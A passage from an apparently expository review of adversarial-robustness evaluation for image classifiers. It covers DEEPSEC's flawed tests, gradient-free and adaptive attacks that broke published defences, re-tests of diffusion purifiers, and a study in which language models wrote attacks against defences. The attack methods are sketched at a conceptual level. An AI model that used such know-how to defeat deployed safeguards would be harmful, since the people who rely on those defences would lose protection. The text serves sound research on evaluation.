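The average also combined attacks under different norms. According to Carlini, 50% were ℓ∞ attacks, 45% ℓ2 and 5% ℓ0. Suppose one defence withstands 90% of the ℓ∞ attacks and 30% of the rest, while another withstands 30% of the ℓ∞ attacks, 95% of the ℓ2 attacks and 45% of the ℓ0 attacks. Both average 60%, but someone choosing a defence would not treat them as interchangeable.

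Some of the budgets made the test meaningless. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual one. A budget of 0.2 is more than half the smallest distance that Risse and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes, so no classifier can be perfectly robust at that budget. Other tests went up to 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same grey rectangle by moving every pixel value to the middle of the scale. A classifier must give that rectangle one label, so with ten equally common classes no defence can have a robust accuracy above 10%. At 0.6, the attacker can turn any picture into a faint version of any other.

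Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC tested defences against attacks they were never meant to stop, for example by running ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks against a defence trained only for ℓ∞. He asked only that the authors say when a test goes beyond a defence's stated threat model, which is reasonable because failing such a test does not contradict anything the inventors claimed. The objection would be the weakest of his points if it meant that nobody should run these tests, since someone choosing a defence may well want to know how it performs against attacks in other norms.

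### Errors in the code and the statistics

Carlini checked four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one significant flaw in each. The table gives the attacks' success rates on MNIST.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Carlini's comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | His own code, on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | The official code |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier research |
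| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier research |

The FGSM figure is the most damaging because it comes from the same model. The BIM and PGD figures are less direct evidence because the earlier researchers may have attacked a model that was easier to fool.

DEEPSEC implemented PGD-based adversarial training incorrectly. It trained partly on clean images when the method calls for adversarial examples only, used a small network when the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Carlini thought these differences might explain why the method did worse than the simpler form of adversarial training.

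The authors should have suspected a problem when an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 succeeded less often on MNIST than one with a budget of 0.2. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples within its budget.

DEEPSEC reported no measure of variation. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much spread, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so two attacks would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averaging 16 runs would have cut the standard error to 1.7 points, and repeating FGSM takes little compute. However, chance doesn't explain the gap between 30.4% and 66%, because 66% is nearly five standard deviations above the average.

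DEEPSEC's success rates for two other attacks, LLC and ILLC, are hard to compare because DEEPSEC calculated them on different sets of pictures. LLC pushes a picture in one step towards the class the model gives the lowest probability, and ILLC does the same in many small steps. DEEPSEC reported that LLC succeeded 39% of the time against PGD-based adversarial training and ILLC only 16.3%, which makes LLC look stronger. But it tested the defence only on the examples that had fooled the undefended model, which were 134 of the 1,000 pictures for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the defence on about 52 pictures and ILLC on 163.

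### The authors' reply

A maintainer of DEEPSEC replied in the GitHub discussion that the paper's second section begins by assuming an attacker who knows the model in full but is unaware of any defence. The maintainer also argued that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge and skill, and that nobody can prove that a given adaptive attack is the best one.

That is true, and RobustBench's maintainers gave much the same reason for using fixed attacks, but it doesn't justify replaying old examples. DEEPSEC could have run its 16 attacks, unchanged, directly on each defended model. This takes no special skill, and AutoAttack used the same approach a year later. DEEPSEC's maintainer noted that users could run the attacks this way themselves by loading a defended model in place of the original. This would work for most of the defences, but the published tables did not include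 those results.

Carlini replied in March 2019 that the two sides would not agree on what a security evaluation is, and asked only that the paper say "transfer-only" wherever it drew a general conclusion, including in the abstract. He reported that a speaker at another security conference had already cited DEEPSEC as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access. The last change to DEEPSEC's code was on 21 May 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects.

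### Defences that failed a second test

A year before DEEPSEC, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* how far a published score could fall. They suspected that several defences merely hid their gradients, so they used SPSA, an attack that needs only the model's outputs.

The attack draws a random pattern $v$ of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value. It moves the picture a small distance $\delta$ along the pattern, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and compares the loss $J$ at the two places:

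$$g=\frac{J(x+\delta v)-J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

$J$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the model is wrong. Averaged over many patterns, $g$ estimates the direction in which $J$ rises. The attack moves the picture in the opposite direction, returns it to the allowed region if it has left, and repeats.

| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy in original type of test | Accuracy in re-test |
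|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
| Transformations without gradients | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |

Uesato and colleagues standardised the conditions, so the original scores they report differ slightly from those in the defence papers. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean the picture, had appeared 28 points better than adversarial training but turned out to be at least 30 points worse. They also describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to transferred examples but had 0% accuracy under a direct attack, which is the case that DEEPSEC's method could not detect.

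*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks evaded ten detection methods in 2017. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on giving the attacker misleading gradients. They recommended that every paper on a defence include an adaptive attack designed after the defence is complete.

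Most inventors soon ran adaptive tests on their defences, but these tests weren't enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from recent conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had already undergone adaptive tests. Most ended up no more robust than a baseline model without the defence. The researchers offered their code or adversarial examples to the inventors. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that group had not answered the first message.

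The auditors needed no new techniques. Many researchers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor guide to whether the attack would succeed, so even a perfect search might have produced no error. Several papers claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training, but the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen because a model doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples if the attack used in training fails to find them.

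No single strategy was enough for all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. They grouped their methods under six themes, and the most common, attacking the whole defence including any preprocessing, applied to only seven defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Carlini and colleagues later tested that conclusion with language models. They gave each model a defence's paper and code and asked for adversarial examples that break it. In March 2025 the best system broke 21% of the real defences. Another system broke 75% of the simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. The systems used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to what an automated auditor could do today.

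### Re-tests of diffusion-based purification

Most recent re-tests concern defences built on diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove random noise in many small steps. A diffusion purifier adds noise meant to mask any adversarial alteration in the incoming picture, then uses the model to remove the noise before a classifier sees the result. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that these defences are hard to test because computing exact gradients through so many steps takes a lot of memory and the randomness makes the attack unstable.

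DiffPure, a purifier from 2022, showed lower robust accuracy as attacks improved. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing adaptive tests insufficient and measured 45.83% robust accuracy using the full gradient, averaged over many random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used a stronger attack, in which the attacker knew the random numbers that the purifier would use. Robust accuracy then fell to 16.8%, according to the account of these re-tests in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

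Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A service can keep its random numbers secret, so 45.83% is closer to what an attacker could achieve with one attempt. The lower figure indicates that much of the protection came from unpredictability and that the purifier removed few of the alterations.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blamed earlier scores on inaccurate gradients and on tests that purified each adversarial example only once. When they corrected both, the defence collapsed. They also broke it with smooth, low-frequency alterations guided by human perception. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, list standard diffusion purifiers at 0.0% accuracy under DiffBreak, but that figure is not comparable with the other two because such alterations are not the same as changes of at most 8/255.

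Wesego and Rooshenas also re-tested CLIPure, a more recent purifier, and reduced two of its scores, 91.1% and 88.0%, to 0.0%. Purifiers that work by optimisation adjust the picture repeatedly before classifying it. An attack that leaves this loop out of its gradient solves an easier problem than attacking the full defence. Wesego and Rooshenas were proposing a rival defence, so they had a motive to find CLIPure weak. Their motive matters little for this result, because anyone can check a successful attack, but it is a reason to be more suspicious of their own defence's score.

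### Variation between runs

A purifier can give different answers to the same picture, so two very different defences can get the same score. Suppose a test submits each altered picture once and finds 45% accuracy. The purifier might withstand the attack every time on 45% of the pictures and never on the rest, or it might withstand it 45% of the time on every picture. If the attacker can submit each picture ten times, the first defence still protects 45% of the pictures, but the second protects only about 0.03%. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected, as Kassis and colleagues did, that scoring a random defence once understates the risk from repeated attempts.

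These attacks also require so much computation that they are tested on small samples. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a purifier with just nine diffusion steps. The attack ran for two days on two high-end processors, each handling 16 pictures a day, so the sample was 64 pictures, of which nine were classified correctly. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25%. *NADD* (2026) used 512 pictures, also to limit computation. At an accuracy near 50%, that gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is too wide to separate neighbours on a leaderboard.

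Running an attack for more steps can change measured accuracy more than repeating the evaluation with new random draws. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on images of web pages like those AI agents read. Rescoring three of the purifiers with 32 new draws of noise changed their accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Continuing the attack to 180 iterations and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. The interval for the 15-point drop is wide, from 2.5 to 30 points, because the check covered only 20 pages.

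The same study raised the budget to 128/255 on ten pages, enough to turn a page entirely grey, and the two purifiers still kept 30% and 35% accuracy. Some of those answers may have been correct by chance. Otherwise the attack was still failing to find adversarial examples, and the accuracies at smaller budgets are probably too high as well.

### How far the failures generalise

A successful re-test proves that a particular score was too high, but it doesn't show what share of published scores are wrong. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. That is about 2% of the 1,652 candidate papers. Nobody knows how many of the others would fail, because most have never been independently tested.

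All 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues evaluated failed. They chose defences accepted at three leading conferences and took only one wherever several shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. Because this sample was not random, the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. In a random sample, 13 failures out of 13 would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of such defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues reported every defence they had initially selected, so they did not pick the 13 because their attacks had succeeded. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a collection of known failures.

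Publication probably skews the record further. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to present one new kind of failure along with many defences that share it. An auditor who fails to break a defence has even less to publish.

Croce and Hein's re-test of 49 models with AutoAttack comes closer to a survey. It found scores more than ten points too high for 13 of the models. Later summaries overstate this result. Talluri, for example, writes in one place that the scores were that far off in most cases.

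Robustness certificates also need auditing, because a bug in the verification program can make a certificate wrong. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a test set that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

The failures are also concentrated in certain kinds of defence, such as detectors, purifiers, random transformations and unusual activation functions. Ordinary adversarial training has held up since 2018, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes it as robust in practice, though costly for large models. Most leaderboard entries use adversarial training, so the record of broken defences is a poor guide to how many leaderboard scores are badly wrong.
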